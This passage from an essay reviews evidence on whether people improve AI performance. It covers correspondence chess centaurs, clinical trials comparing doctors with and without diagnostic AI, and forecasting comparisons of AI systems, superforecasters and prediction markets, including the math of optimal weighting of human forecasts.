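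Edwards nevertheless believes that people contribute a great deal. In his account of the championship, he describes his new opening ideas and long-term plans as "computer checked but human inspired and directed". His best example is a 2017 game against Evgeny Lobanov, then the Russian correspondence champion. On move 12, Edwards, playing White, made a bishop move that seemed to lose a piece. Engines rejected it for days. But the move allowed a bishop sacrifice four moves later that wins by force, and the engines confirmed this when Edwards entered the moves up to that point. He knew to look for the sacrifice because he had written a book about that type.

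This is an example of a useful override. Edwards recognized a pattern, suspected that the engine had discarded the line too early, and made it analyze the line again. He did not out-calculate the engine. An evaluation of the kind Regan used would probably have marked the winning move as a serious mistake.

The example predates the current generation of engines, which evaluate positions with neural networks. In a second article, *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (2023), Edwards writes that these engines have changed everything. He used them to check his old games and found serious errors in almost all of them. He sees slow maneuvering behind fixed pawns as the main hope for people, because a plan there can take more moves than an engine looks ahead.

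Edwards tried this in the 32nd final against Sergey Osipov. He wanted to force Osipov to advance a pawn on the queen's side three times, and the first advance took 37 moves. The second would have taken more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, and either player may claim a draw after 50 such moves. Edwards changed plans, and the game ended in a draw after 119 moves. He may well have understood the position better than his engines did, but this did not win him the game.

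Other players think people no longer matter. One contributor to *ELO rating*, a discussion on the Lichess forum, points out that the ICCF's 2024 Candidates event had produced 136 draws and one decisive game. The loser of that game blundered with a move outside the engine's top five. *Correspondence Chess in the 2020s* (Chess for All Ages, 2021), whose author still plays in order to learn, calls the results mechanical and the titles meaningless.

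These results can't settle whether people still improve an engine's play. When both players use strong engines, a game ends in a draw unless one of them makes a fairly large mistake. A person could therefore improve an engine's moves throughout a game, or make them slightly worse, and still draw. Nickel (2025), in *Not all draws are the same*, puts the share of draws in many correspondence tournaments at about 98%. At that rate, a player who won every decisive game would score only 51%, or a lead of seven Elo points.

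Even a large difference between two correspondence players would show only that one human-engine team was better than the other, and the reason might again be hardware. Edwards blames Russian players' poor result in a recent team championship on sanctions that cut them off from powerful computers. In the 33rd final, however, three of the ten players who shared the title were Russian. When almost every game is a draw, differences in hardware are as hard to detect as differences between people.

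Organizers have begun looking for ways to distinguish stronger players from weaker ones. In November 2025, a tournament of 13 players began testing a scoring system by Venceslav Rutar, which divides the points for a draw 3–1 if one side finishes with more material and 2–2 otherwise. According to a participant in the forum thread *ICCF tries to value draws*, another event starts games from unbalanced openings like those in engine championships. Both changes could reveal differences between centaurs. To measure what the people contribute, the organizers would also have to admit some engines that play without human help, on the same hardware as their opponents.

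Edwards calls it a fantasy that someone could draw with correspondence masters just by running Stockfish on a laptop, and he invites anyone who disagrees to prove him wrong. In the 33rd final, a player who drew all 16 games this way would have finished half a point behind the ten champions.

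## Medical experiments that compare doctor, AI, and doctor with AI

A medical trial can easily give doctors and an AI the same cases, whereas chess tournaments rarely gave centaurs and engines the same computers. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 doctors from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions about skin disease. The doctors first answered alone. They then saw the answer given by an AI system called CORA, along with the passages it cited, and could keep or change their first answer. CORA searches guidelines and textbooks before it answers.

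The doctors were right 70.8% of the time alone and 82.6% of the time after seeing CORA's answers. By the paper's counts, CORA alone was right 87.5% of the time on the same questions. The table sorts all 736 decisions by who was right at first.

| Right at first | Decisions | Doctor's final answer right |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 473 | 467 |
| Only the doctor (opportunity) | 48 | 31 |
| Only CORA (risk) | 171 | 110 |
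| Neither | 44 | 0 |

The doctors' final answers were wrong in 67 cases that CORA got right, and right in 31 cases that CORA got wrong. The doctors had some sense of when to reject CORA's answer, since they kept their own in 65% of the opportunity cases and rejected CORA's in 36% of the risk cases, a ratio of 1.8. They needed a ratio of about 3.6 to match CORA.

*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) tested a different workflow, which brought doctors closer to the AI's score. Seventy US doctors worked through up to six written cases in an hour, using a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 instructed to act as a diagnostic colleague. One group consulted the AI from the start. The other first wrote its own answers, using ordinary resources such as Google and medical reference sites, and then gave them to the AI, which compared them with its own and commented on the differences.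 Two doctors graded the answers on a 19-point scale without knowing who or what had written them.

The doctors scored 75% before using the AI and 82% afterwards, and those who consulted it from the start scored 85%. GPT-4 alone scored 87% according to the paper's results section and 90% according to its abstract. Its lead over the doctors who used it was not statistically significant, but the AI-alone score comes from only 30 answers, so the trial could easily have missed a real difference.

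### The trial that opened the debate

Everett and colleagues were following up a surprising result from Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*. In that trial, 50 doctors worked on the same set of cases with the same scoring scheme. Half, chosen at random, could use GPT-4 as well as ordinary resources. Their median score was 76%, against 74% for the others. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, as Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) report in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*. After statistical adjustment, GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it.

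*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* calls these results "sobering" for supporters of human–AI collaboration. The doctors hardly gained from a tool that could outscore them. But the estimated gain of two points has a confidence interval from −4 to 8, so the tool may have raised their scores noticeably or lowered them somewhat. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* adds that the comparison with GPT-4 alone was exploratory, and that the trial did not establish why the doctors gained so little.

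The same group got a better result with treatment decisions. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), 92 doctors decided how to manage the patients in five written cases. Those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher than those without it and took about two minutes longer per case. Their scores differed from those of GPT-4 alone by less than one point. Doctors may find it easier to use advice about a plan with many parts, because they can add a forgotten test or precaution without giving up their own view.

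McDuff and colleagues (2025) at Google found a larger gain in diagnosis in *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models*. They gave 20 doctors 302 difficult published cases and counted an answer as right if the correct diagnosis appeared anywhere in a list of up to ten. The table compares this trial with the other diagnostic trials.

| Trial | Test | Doctor without AI | Doctor with AI | AI alone |
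|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chanda and colleagues | Multiple-choice questions | 71% | 83% | 87.5% |
| Everett and colleagues | Unpublished cases, 19-point scale | 75% | 82% or 85% | 87% or 90% |
| McDuff and colleagues | Published cases, ten guesses | 36%, or 44% with web search | 52% | 59% |
| Goh and colleagues | Unpublished cases, 19-point scale | 74% | 76% | 92% |

Using the AI raised doctors' scores by two to 16 points, but none of these trials found synergy. Doctors who used the AI always scored below the AI alone, though the difference was not always statistically significant.

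Several other recent studies compare only two of the three arms. *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial in which 76 doctors diagnosed five cases each. Doctors with internet search and an AI called RaDaR were right 49% of the time, compared with 28% for doctors with internet search only. This is substantial augmentation, but the comparison cannot test for synergy because it leaves out the AI working alone.

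Studies that compare doctors and an AI working separately don't measure how well they perform together. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026) found that an AI system ranked the right diagnosis first more often than each of the eight participating doctors, by 7 to 47 points. Microsoft researchers tested a system on 304 case conferences from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. According to Margondai and colleagues, the system was right in 80% to 85.5% of cases and 21 doctors averaged 20%, but the doctors were generalists who could not use search engines or ask colleagues, and the cases were unusually hard. *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses* (Revell, 2026) reported in October that Microsoft's tool was more than twice as accurate as general physicians.

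### Underweighting advice and counting evidence twice

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) measured how far 227 radiologists changed their estimates of disease when they saw an AI's estimates, using chest X-rays from 324 past patients. The radiologists saw each X-ray with or without the AI's probabilities of disease, and with or without the patient's clinical history (the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results). The AI used only the X-ray. Since most of the conditions they assessed have no definitive test, the researchers judged accuracy against the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists.

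The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Its AUC was 0.85, which means that if one patient has a disease and another does not, the AI gives the first a higher probability of having it 85% of the time. A formula that combined the AI's estimates with the radiologists' had an AUC of 0.88, so the radiologists' estimates contained useful information that the AI's lacked. But seeing the AI's estimates did not make the radiologists more accurate on average, even though it moved their estimates 18% closer to the AI's. Seeing the patient's clinical history reduced their average error by 4%.

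To find out what went wrong, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a model of how the radiologists changed their minds:

log-odds after seeing the AI = b × (evidence from the AI) + d × (log-odds before)

The AI's evidence is the logarithm of a ratio: how likely its estimate would be if the patient had the disease, divided by how likely it would be otherwise. An ideal reasoner would give a weight of 1 to both their own opinion and the AI's evidence. The radiologists gave their own opinion a weight of 0.88 and the AI's evidence a weight of 0.26. AI evidence that should have multiplied the odds of disease by four therefore multiplied the radiologists' estimated odds by only about 1.4.

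Distrust does not seem to explain this, because only 16% of the radiologists who answered a closing survey thought the AI was inaccurate. Bonuses for accuracy made no significant difference either. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), an experiment on how people respond to AI recommendations, also found that participants gave the advice too little weight.

Underweighting the AI's advice loses some of its benefit but cannot make a doctor worse, because every adjustment is in the right direction and only too small. The radiologists also treated the AI's estimate as independent of their own, although both came from the same X-ray, and this mistake can do harm. Suppose that 10% of patients have a certain condition. A radiologist notices a faint shadow and estimates the probability at 50%, while the AI gives 30%. Since 30% is well above 10%, the AI's estimate seems to support the diagnosis,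 and the radiologist raises the estimate. But the AI's lower estimate already takes the same shadow into account, so it may be a reason for the radiologist to lower the estimate.

The researchers calculated that treating the two estimates as independent would push a radiologist in the wrong direction in 22.5% of assessments. The AI's advice increased the average error in these assessments and in another 52%, where the same mistake could make the radiologist overreact. In the remaining 25%, the advice reduced the error by two to three times as much as it increased it in the others. The overall average barely changed because these effects roughly cancelled out.

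An AI's estimate can also distract doctors from information that only they have. *Does AI Crowd Out Context?* reports on radiologists who read chest X-rays with varied access to AI predictions and clinical history. Without the AI's prediction, the history improved their assessments most in the cases where it was most valuable, but the pattern reversed when they saw the prediction. Radiologists with a more precise reading of the image should rely somewhat less on the history, but the history's contribution fell by about 2.6 times as much as this could justify. The radiologists worked just as actively but paid less attention to the history.

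### Accepting wrong advice

Doctors who underuse good advice can still follow bad advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale. The radiologists saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers had simulated the product and made its suggestions right for the first ten mammograms, to build trust, and wrong for 12 of the next 40.

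| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderate | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

The table compares wrong advice with right advice. Right advice may have raised the scores in the middle column, so the table probably overstates the harm of wrong advice compared with no advice. Better evidence of harm comes from a simulation with 223 health professionals, cited in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, in which wrong AI recommendations lowered accuracy significantly below its unaided level. Dratsch and colleagues also made the AI wrong in 30% of the later cases, an error rate high enough that a hospital would hopefully notice it.

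In the dermatology trial, doctors gave up a right answer in 17 of the 48 cases where CORA was wrong. CORA's citations seem to have strongly influenced them. When doctors thought at least one cited passage supported CORA's wrong answer, they gave up their right answer in 15 of 23 cases. When they saw no support, they did so in 2 of 25. Chanda and colleagues suggest that a passage about the right disease or drug can look like proof even if it does not establish the answer. However, the numbers are small, and doctors who already found CORA persuasive may have judged its citations more generously.

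The same doctors accepted correct advice 64% of the time when they had been wrong. Telling them to trust CORA more would have raised their average score, since CORA was usually right when they disagreed, but they would also have lost some of their 31 good corrections.

AI advice can also make mistakes harder to catch later, because a doctor who is confident in a wrong diagnosis has less reason to order another test or ask a colleague. In the rare-disease trial by Chen and colleagues, doctors with RaDaR reported high confidence in 66% of their wrong diagnoses, compared with 27% for doctors who used only internet search.

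Doctors may be less easily swayed by AI in a real clinic. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomized trial with real patients, looked for signs that doctors had simply copied a chatbot's assessments. A classifier did little better than chance at distinguishing the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from the notes of those who did not. This suggests that doctors did not simply copy the chatbot, but it does not show whether they rejected the suggestions they should have.

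### When the AI does not get the facts

An AI can also fail because the person using it leaves out important symptoms. *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (Bean et al., 2025) describes an experiment in which 1,298 members of the British public read medical scenarios and said what might be wrong and what kind of care to seek. When the researchers entered the full scenarios, the chatbots named a relevant condition in 95% of cases and chose the right kind of care in 56%. People who used the same chatbots named a relevant condition less than 35% of the time and chose the right kind of care less than 45% of the time. They did no better than people who used whatever they normally would at home.

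In the transcripts, users often described only some of the symptoms, and when a chatbot did mention the right condition, they did not always include it in their answer. Testing a chatbot on the full scenario is therefore a poor measure of how well it will advise a patient.

Doctors know better which facts matter, so they presumably lose less information in this way. Goh and colleagues suggested that poor prompting might explain why GPT-4 helped their doctors so little, but did not test this. Everett and colleagues had doctors paste the whole case into the AI, which largely removes the problem and may explain part of the improvement.

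### Combinations that did better than either side

Doctors can improve an AI's diagnoses if a program combines their diagnoses with the AI's. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) combined doctors' 40,762 lists of possible diagnoses for 2,133 written cases with the answers of five language models. Mixed groups of doctors and models were more accurate than single doctors, groups of doctors, single models or groups of models. The researchers attribute this to doctors and models making different kinds of errors.

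None of these doctors saw an AI's answer, so they could neither ignore good advice nor follow bad advice. The study is strong evidence that doctors know things that the models of the time missed. It did not test doctors as supervisors, because the program made the final choice. A hospital could use the same method, but it would have to collect the doctors' diagnoses before showing them the AI's.

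Dividing the cases between doctors and AI can also keep doctors from reacting badly to AI advice. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) cites a 2022 simulation by Leibig and colleagues in which radiologists and an AI together did better at breast cancer screening than either did alone. The AI decided the cases where its confidence was high and referred the rest to a radiologist. But the AI alone was less accurate than the average radiologist, as in the clinical data sets where Campagner and colleagues found synergy.

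Agarwal and colleagues calculated how such a division would work with their AI, which was better than most radiologists. Radiologists did better than the AI when it was uncertain, so the best policy gave them many of those cases. If missing a disease is very costly, the policy involves radiologists in about half of the cases, mostly without showing them the AI's estimate. If a missed disease costs less than $100, the AI decides almost every case, because a radiologist's reading costs about $10. Nobody tried this policy on new patients, but it shows how people can improve a stronger AI's results when the AI's uncertainty identifies the cases that people would judge better.

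The workflow trial by Everett and colleagues is encouraging for doctors who see the AI's answers. They gained seven to ten points on the cases where Goh and colleagues had found a gain of two. The comparison is imperfect because the doctors were different and many of them already used AI regularly. Those who wrote down their own answers first may also have gained partly from looking at the case again. The AI's second opinion may not have been fully independent, because the doctor's answers seemed to influence GPT-4's analysis in the transcripts, despite instructions to the contrary.

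*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* found that the format of an AI's advice also had a large overall effect on doctors' accuracy. Doctors who saw a language model's standard answer were 5 points more accurate than those without advice, and doctors who saw a list of possible diagnoses were 2.5 points more accurate. Neither gain was statistically significant.

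It is unclear how many of these gains hold with the AI models of 2026. This year's dermatology and rare-disease trials both found that doctors still do better with AI than without it, but both used fairly small models that a hospital can run on its own computers. Zöller and colleagues used models available by mid-2024, and nobody seems to have published a trial that compares doctors, AI, and doctors with AI using one of the strongest models of 2026.

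The dermatology data allow a rough estimate for a more accurate AI. On the larger set of questions from which the trial drew its sample, CORA was right 93% of the time when it used OpenAI's GPT-5, which is no longer a leading model. If the doctors had the right answer to about half of its errors, as in the trial, opportunity cases would fall from 6.5% to under 4%. To avoid lowering accuracy, the doctors would then have to be about seven times as likely to reject the AI's answer in opportunity cases as in risk cases, up from 3.6 times. In the trial, they were only 1.8 times as likely. A program that combines the doctors' and the AI's separate answers might still be slightly more accurate than the AI alone, but doctors with the final say would probably lower the accuracy of an AI this accurate by more than they lowered CORA's in the trial.

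### What written cases leave out

Before an AI can diagnose a written case, someone has to examine the patient, decide which findings matter and write them down. The AI-alone arm in these trials therefore includes a lot of human work. The rare-disease study by Chen and colleagues suggests how much this work matters. RaDaR listed the right diagnosis among its top five in 67% of cases when it had doctors' full notes from a hospital in Beijing, but in only 35% when it had just a standardized list of the patient's symptoms and signs.

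A written case also tends to contain everything needed to solve it, whereas a doctor in a clinic has to find out what is missing. Some newer tests are closer to clinical practice. Microsoft's tool works through a case step by step, and *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* tested an AI that makes suggestions while the doctor is talking to a simulated patient. Neither setting requires the AI to notice that a patient looks much sicker than the notes suggest.

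*Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* points out that when choosing a treatment, doctors have to consider what patients want, what the health system can provide and how the illness may develop, and that sometimes the best choice is to wait. For example, a patient may refuse an operation that a textbook recommends. If the AI lacks this information, a doctor who changes its plan makes a useful correction, but scoring based on the textbook would count the change as a mistake.

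Simple accuracy also treats all errors alike. Agarwal and colleagues estimated from radiologists' recommendations that the radiologists considered a false alarm about half as bad as a missed disease. By that standard, overrides that catch six missed diseases and cause ten false alarms do more good than harm, although they lower accuracy.

Written tests can also put doctors at a disadvantage by not letting them look things up. *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* tested 42 orthopedic doctors on 40 cases before and after they saw an AI's suggestions, and did not let them consult textbooks or guidelines in between. A good reference book might have produced some of the same improvement. In the trial by McDuff and colleagues, web search alone produced about half the gain that the AI did.

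### Scoring and familiar test cases

The 19-point scale that Goh, Everett and their colleagues used gives credit for plausible diagnoses, findings for and against each one, the final diagnosis and the next steps. A language model can write all of this in seconds. A doctor with an hour for six cases may notice a finding but not type it, and so lose points without having misjudged the patient. GPT-4's lead of 16 percentage points therefore does not mean it would have diagnosed 16 more patients in a hundred correctly.

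As precautions, Everett and colleagues counted only the AI's first three diagnoses and next steps, although it had produced more, and kept the graders from knowing which answers came from the AI. But only the final diagnosis had a predefined right answer, so the rest of the score depended on the graders' opinions. The total score also hid a difference between the two workflows. Doctors who used the AI from the start scored nine points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps than those who consulted it second, but their total scores did not differ significantly.

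Counting a list of guesses as one answer can also help the AI. Chen and colleagues compared RaDaR with the medical records of 113 patients whose rare diseases had taken a long time to diagnose. For 61% of them, RaDaR listed the right disease at an earlier visit than the one where doctors first recorded suspecting it. But RaDaR could list up to ten diseases at every visit, and a doctor may consider several without recording them all. A doctor given RaDaR's list would still have had to decide which diseases to test for.

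*A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) describes why it is hard to choose a better measure. Outcomes such as deaths matter more to patients than points on a scale, but they also depend on many things besides the AI. A trial that measured such outcomes would probably need far more patients to detect a difference.

An AI may also have seen the test cases during training. If it remembers the answers, it will score better on the test than on new patients, and the trial will understate how often a doctor could correct it. *Quo Vadis, AI-Empowered Doctor?* cites a study in which GPT-4 did significantly worse on unpublished cases than on published ones. CORA's questions came mostly from public collections. With GPT-5, CORA scored 93% on these and 80.5% on questions from case reports published after the model's training. But the newer questions also required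 a written answer instead of a choice from a list, so they may have been harder.

Nobody had published the cases used in the trials by Goh, Everett and their colleagues, so memorized answers cannot explain GPT-4's high scores. But like almost all test cases, these had known answers. *Comparing Diagnostic Accuracy of Clinical Professionals and Large Language Models*, a review of 30 studies, rated most of those studies at high risk of bias, mainly for this reason. Patients whose illness nobody identified do not become test cases, so these trials cannot compare how doctors and AI handle such patients.

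## Human judgment added to machine forecasts

An AI cannot have memorized the outcome of an event that has not happened yet. Researchers therefore ask people and AI systems for the probability of events such as an interest-rate cut or a company's stock-market listing, and wait to see what happens. If the people and the AI systems forecast separately, researchers can later calculate how well a combination of their forecasts would have done.

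The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score:

Brier score = (forecast − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster who gives an event an 80% chance scores 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

If the event's true chance was 70%, this forecaster's expected score is 0.7 × 0.04 + 0.3 × 0.64 = 0.22. A perfect forecaster would have said 70% and had an expected score of 0.21. The difference of 0.01 is the square of the forecaster's error of 0.1 and comes from a lack of skill. The other 0.21 comes from the event's uncertainty. Two forecasters with similar Brier scores can therefore differ a lot in skill.

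### Where AI forecasters stand in 2026

AI systems now forecast better than the general public and about as well as the best individual people. The most widely used test is ForecastBench (Karger and colleagues, 2024). In its first round, superforecasters, who have a record of exceptional accuracy in forecasting tournaments, clearly beat the best language model. Their median forecast had a Brier score of 0.111 (lower is better), and the public's had a score of 0.145. A year later, *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) reported a score of 0.108 on the same questions for a system in which AI agents search the news separately and a supervisor agent looks into their disagreements.

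In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, announced that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. According to its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, the leading system, from Cassi AI, ranked above superforecasters on questions taken from prediction markets and forecasting sites.

However, the superforecasters last made forecasts for ForecastBench in July 2024. The institute compares them with today's systems by adjusting for question difficulty, and Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares improving machines with people's performance two years ago. Good Judgment sells human forecasts and so has a stake in the comparison, but the institute lists the same problem among its own caveats and has planned a new superforecaster round. The human sample is also small.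 *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) counts only 57 resolved market questions from the 2024 round.

The forecasting website Metaculus makes a fairer comparison, because its professional forecasters (Pros) and AI systems (bots) answer the same questions in the same season, and the bots can't see the Pros' forecasts. Metaculus combines the forecasts of ten Pros into one team forecast, and does the same for the ten bots that did best on other questions. The table gives the bot team's average score against the Pro team, as reported in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026). A score of zero would mean that the teams did equally well.

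| Season | Bot team's score against the Pros | Statistically significant lead for the Pros |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The best Pros are still slightly ahead of the bots individually. Four of the ten Pros beat every bot in the summer, down from nine in the spring. In August, AI systems held five of the top ten places in the Metaculus Cup, which ranks people and bots together, according to *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026). De Neufville works with one of the companies that entered. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) concludes that AI now equals or beats the best people on traditional forecasting questions. That seems fair, though there is better evidence that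 AI equals them than that it beats them.

Prediction markets are a harder standard. On sites such as Polymarket, people bet on events, and the price of a bet can be read as a probability. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) notes that a panel of people who each answer once differs greatly from a market, where traders choose what to bet on and keep reacting to news and to each other. The paper's AI crowd had about twice the market's Brier score.

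*ForecastGym* (Tao, Li and Fan, 2026) used 144 questions from September to test newer models that could read search results. The market scored 0.176 and the models between 0.208 and 0.244, where lower is better. The models nearly matched the market on standard sports bets but fell behind on questions such as album sales, where the traders seemed to have better information. For one album, every search service returned projections of at most 46,000 first-week units. Market prices implied a 99% chance of more than 50,000, and the album opened with 61,000. When the models did much worse than the market, Tao and colleagues attribute nearly three times as much of the gap to missing public information as to the models misreading the information they had.

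### The best weight for a human forecast

Suppose that an AI and a person each estimate an event's probability, and that neither is too high or too low on average. Let a be the typical size of the AI's error, h the typical size of the person's, and r the correlation between the errors. If the person's forecast gets a weight of w and the AI's gets 1 − w, the average squared error of the mixture is

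(1 − w)²a² + w²h² + 2w(1 − w)·r·a·h

As w rises from zero, this expression first falls and then rises, or rises from the start. Setting its slope to zero gives the best weight on the person:

w = (a² − r·a·h) / (a² + h² − 2·r·a·h)

The bottom of the fraction is the average squared difference between the two forecasts, so it is positive unless they always agree. The best weight is therefore above zero only if a² is greater than r·a·h, or

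r < a / h

So a person whose errors are 1.5 times as large as the AI's can still help, as long as the correlation between their errors and the AI's is below two thirds. In the table, the AI's error is always 1.

| Person's error (h) | Correlation (r) | Best weight on the person | Squared error at the best weight | Squared error with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 50% | −25% | −25% |
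| 1 | 0.9 | 50% | −5% | −5% |
| 1.5 | 0 | 31% | −31% | −19% |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 14% | −4% | +19% |
| 1.5 | 0.7 | None | 0 | +34% |

In the fourth row, the person's forecast can lower the AI's squared error by about 4%, but a simple average of the two forecasts raises it by 19%. Any weight on the person below 29%, which is twice the best weight, lowers the error. An organization that gives a less accurate person equal weight could easily conclude that people have nothing to add, when it has only given them too much weight.

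The same thing happened with bots in the Metaculus summer tournament. The team of the ten best bots nearly matched the Pros, but a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08. The weaker bots' forecasts may well have contained information that the best bots' forecasts lacked, but they had too much influence on the combined forecast.

When the person and the AI are equally accurate, the best weight is always one half, and the mixture lowers the squared error by (1 − r)/2. The Pros and the best bots are now about equal, so averaging their forecasts should beat the bots alone unless they make nearly identical errors. They probably don't, since Metaculus found in the spring that the Pros did better on 64% of the questions, while many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. Its report compares the two teams but does not score their average.

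Such a test would need more questions than one season provides; the Pros and bots shared 99 in the spring. Suppose the AI's Brier score is 0.10, of which 0.08 comes from the events' own uncertainty and 0.02 from the AI's errors. Then, in the fourth row of the table, the person's help lowers the score by only 0.0007. On a single question, the mixture's score typically differs from the AI's by 0.017, so a researcher would need roughly 2,000 questions for an even chance of detecting the improvement. If the person and the AI were equally accurate, with a correlation of 0.5, about 300 questions would be enough.

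### A regression test of what people add

Researchers rarely know an event's true probability, so they have to estimate the weight from outcomes. They can do this with a regression:

outcome − AI forecast = w × (human forecast − AI forecast) + remainder

Suppose an AI gives each of 100 events a 60% chance and a person gives each 80%. If 60 of the events happen, the person's higher forecasts contained no useful information, and w, the weight on the person's forecasts, is zero. If 65 happen, the person was right to go higher but went too far, and w is 0.05/0.20, or 25%. Over many questions, the regression finds the w that would have given the mixture of human and AI forecasts the lowest Brier score. If w is reliably above zero, the human forecasts add useful information. An AI that is epistemically efficient relative to these forecasters would have a w of zero, because their disagreement with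 it would not predict the direction of its errors.

Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026), in *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, derive the same weight by measuring both forecasters' errors against the outcomes instead of the unknown probabilities. In this version, a, h and r include the events' own uncertainty, which they share, so r is much higher than in the table above. A researcher who takes a and h from one version and r from the other will get the wrong weight.

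The test can also credit people with knowledge they don't have. Alur and colleagues found that language models give probabilities too close to 50%, such as 60% for an event whose true chance is 85%. A person who copied such a model's forecasts and exaggerated them would earn a positive weight without knowing anything about the events. To avoid this, researchers should first correct the AI's forecasts for this bias, then test whether people improve them. They should also estimate w on some questions and score the mixture on others, because a weight fitted to known outcomes can never make the mixture score worse than the AI alone on those same questions.

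Even then, the estimate of w is noisy. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (Vaticinus Research, 2026) estimated each forecaster's weight relative to the market price twice, on random halves of the questions, and the two rankings of forecasters hardly agreed. The paper therefore measures how much more probability a statistical model gives to the actual outcomes when it has the forecaster's predictions as well as the market price. Over 25 rounds of ForecastBench, the leading language models raised this probability by about 0.1%, and newer models did no better than those of 2024. Superforecasters raised it by about 9% in the one round they took part in.

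This is good evidence that skilled people knew things the market price didn't reflect. It is less direct evidence that they would improve an AI's forecast, because the comparison was with the price. But if the models added almost nothing to the price, people who added a lot to it would presumably also have improved a forecast that combined the two. The result depends on 56 questions from 2024, and specialized forecasting systems did somewhat better than the ordinary models.

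### Adding market prices to an AI's forecast

Most early experiments tested whether a machine could improve human forecasts, because people were then more accurate. In the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, run by the US intelligence research agency IARPA, teams built systems that combined human forecasters with statistical models. Benjamin and colleagues (2023) reported that one such system was more accurate than a human-only baseline. Halawi and colleagues (2024) built a language-model system that was nearly as accurate as a crowd of human forecasters. A weighted average of the two, with most of the weight on the crowd, was slightly more accurate than the crowd alone. These results show that a less accurate machine can improve people's forecasts, and the same weighting formula applies when the machine is more accurate.

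Alur and colleagues tested mixtures of their AI system's forecasts and market prices on two sets of questions:

| | ForecastBench market questions | Heavily traded markets |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 76 | 1,610, about 322 events |
| Market price alone | 0.097 | 0.111 |
| AI system | 0.085 without the price, 0.075 with it | 0.126 |
| Weighted average of AI and price | 0.079 | 0.106 |
| Weight on the price | 14% (0% to 58%) | 67% (53% to 80%) |

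On the heavily traded markets, the mixture of the AI's forecast and the market price was more accurate than either alone. Adding the price cut the AI's error by about 16%, but the price was already more accurate than the AI. These 1,610 questions also contain less information than 1,610 independent questions would, because they cover each event at five dates.

The 76 ForecastBench questions are closer to the case of a weaker person and a stronger AI. The AI was more accurate than the market without seeing its price, and its score improved by 12% when it saw the price. Unless this was luck, a less accurate crowd improved the forecasts of a more accurate AI. The weighted average seems to contradict this, since it scored slightly worse than the AI and gave the price little weight, but it may have counted the price twice. The AI forecasts in that average scored 0.075, the same as the version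 that had seen the price. If they came from that version, they already reflected the price, and averaging it in again would be unlikely to help.

Many AI entries on ForecastBench have the same problem, because the benchmark gives forecasters the market price. A model that uses the price already combines human and machine judgment, so its score doesn't measure AI alone. Dominus compares the benchmark's own models with and without the price. Converted to Brier scores, where lower is better, the models scored about 0.24 without it and 0.10 with it. Repeating the price would have scored 0.085, so the models' changes to it reduced accuracy. Of 527 forecasters that Dominus tested, 442 scored significantly worse than the market, and none was reliably better after a correction for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest.

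Market prices can also reflect AI forecasts, because traders can consult an AI and bots can trade. If adding a price improves an AI's forecast, the improvement may therefore come from a different AI. This was probably a small problem for the ForecastBench questions of July 2024, because language models were then clearly worse than skilled people, but it is a serious one for prices in late 2026. To measure what people add today, researchers need forecasts from people who have not seen an AI's answer, but even professional forecasters may now use AI for their research.

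Tests from 2026 gave conflicting results on whether combining AI forecasts with market prices improves accuracy. Tao and colleagues found that a combination weighted towards the market was slightly less accurate than the market alone. When one of their models was given the market price, its Brier score improved by 0.018 but was still 0.010 worse than that of the price itself. *Forecasting Future Language* (2026) found that combining the two improved predictions of which words companies would use in their earnings calls.

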